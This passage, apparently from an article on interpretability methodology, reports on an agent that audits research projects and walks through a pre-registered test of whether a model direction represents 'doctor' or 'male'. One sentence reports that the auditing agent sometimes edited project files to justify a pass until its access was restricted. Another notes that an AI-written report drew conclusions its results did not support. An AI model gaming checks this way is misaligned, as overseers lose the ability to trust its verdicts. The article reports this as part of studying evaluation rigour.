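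Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one problem with coherence, such as a conclusion that the results didn't support. Many of the reproducibility failures were mundane, such as missing packages. An item also passed only if it passed in all three runs, which raises the failure rate. Other problems were serious. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the code had used only the first 20 examples, and the full dataset gave 0.72. Another concluded that its results "strongly" supported a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's.

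Human experts found 87 problems in the same projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. When it could not run code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to an average of about 45%. This evidence is limited because only one expert checked each project and the experts were study authors. In early trials, the agent also sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

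Rerunning an experiment catches mistakes and undisclosed choices, but a wrong explanation can survive if the experiment is repeatable. For example, anyone who reruns Makelov and colleagues' code should find the same misleading direction in the GPT-2 MLP. To test an explanation, researchers also have to design an experiment that it could fail.

### One claim from start to finish

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* uses an example to show how to design a test of an interpretability claim. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to choose a gender for the doctor, and it chooses the masculine "el". Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the model's activations that is strong whenever this happens, but in the sentences she has used so far, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. She claims that the direction represents *doctor*. If so,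 the model may be choosing the gender by profession, which would be a bias. But the direction might instead represent *male*, and then it would be no evidence of bias.

She could write the following before testing it.

| Part | What she writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | At layer 12, direction *d* represents that a person is a doctor, whatever their gender |
| Method | *d* is the average activation for doctors minus the average for other people, at the end of the sentence. She saves it and doesn't change it |
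| Test data | 800 new sentences, 200 each about male doctors, female doctors, other men and other women, none of which contains the word "doctor" |
| First prediction | Among the women, *d* separates doctors from others with an AUROC of at least 0.90 |
| Second prediction | Ablating *d* lowers the model's accuracy on questions about the person's job by at least 20 points, and on questions about gender by at most 5 |
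| Baseline | *d* must beat a classifier that sees only the words of each sentence, by at least 0.05 in AUROC |
| Random control | Ablating *d* must harm answers about jobs more than ablating any of 199 control directions |
| Held-out model | The same method and thresholds, on a copy trained from different starting weights |
| Refuted if | The AUROC among the women is below 0.75, or ablation harms answers about gender more than answers about jobs |
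| Doesn't count if | The unaltered model gets fewer than 80% of the questions about jobs right |

The women matter most to the test because "doctor" and "male" lead to different predictions for them. Leaving out the word "doctor" prevents *d* from passing just by detecting that word, and the classifier shows whether other words, such as "patient", would have been enough.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, an arbitrary direction usually has almost no effect, so it is too weak a control for testing a direction *d*. A researcher should instead shuffle the labels on the sentences she used to calculate *d* and recalculate the direction, 199 times. If *d* is no different from these 199 directions, it has only a 1 in 200 chance of having the largest effect.

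A researcher who tests a claim about a direction on a held-out model has to find the direction again in that model by the same method. Separately trained networks can hold similar information along different directions, so a vector copied from the first model could fail even if the claim were true. McCann added steering vectors from one copy of a small Pythia model, unchanged, to other separately trained copies, and they disturbed the output more than they had in the original.

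Suppose she runs the test. Among the women, *d* separates doctors from others with an AUROC of only 0.68. Ablating it lowers accuracy by 6 points on questions about jobs and by 31 on questions about gender. Both results refute the claim, so there is no reason to test the second model. The direction now looks like a representation of *male*, but she chose that interpretation because of these results, so testing it requires its own thresholds and new sentences. The failed test is already useful, because a developer who had removed *d* to stop the model from stereotyping doctors would have damaged its ability to keep track of anyone's gender.

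If the claim had passed on the first model and failed on the second, she could still have defended it for the first. An AUROC between 0.75 and 0.90 would have left the claim undecided.

### Would strict standards stifle exploration?

A researcher who has just started studying a new model doesn't know which layer to look at or what AUROC to expect. Lindsey's team could not have registered a prediction about the Assistant direction before finding it. Thresholds chosen too early can also be bad, as three of McCann's were. If journals and colleagues took only registered results seriously, researchers might stick to safe questions about familiar circuits.

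The usual reply is that researchers can explore freely and then confirm what they find on fresh data. The table for *d*, for example, doesn't limit how the researcher found *d*. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar proposal for machine learning in general, where people also adjust their methods until something works. Hofman and colleagues designed a short template and tried the idea with machine-learning researchers, though they acknowledge that it can't solve every problem.

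Strict tests can lead to discoveries. McCann's explanation failed on the retrained copies, although all the copies seemed, by a standard measure, to have learned the same features. Looking for the reason, McCann found that an SAE trained on one copy was useless on another until a single rotation aligned their activations. McCann credits the thresholds for this discovery because they made the failure impossible to explain away.

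The reply is weaker when fresh data are scarce. New sentences take almost no effort to write, but a laboratory may train only one model of a given size, and an incident such as a security breach happens once. Investigators can then test their explanation on related cases or earlier checkpoints. If neither is possible, they should present it as a hypothesis. For most claims about directions and features, though, the extra work is small. The researcher with the 800 sentences could have run her test in a day, after perhaps months of looking for *d*.
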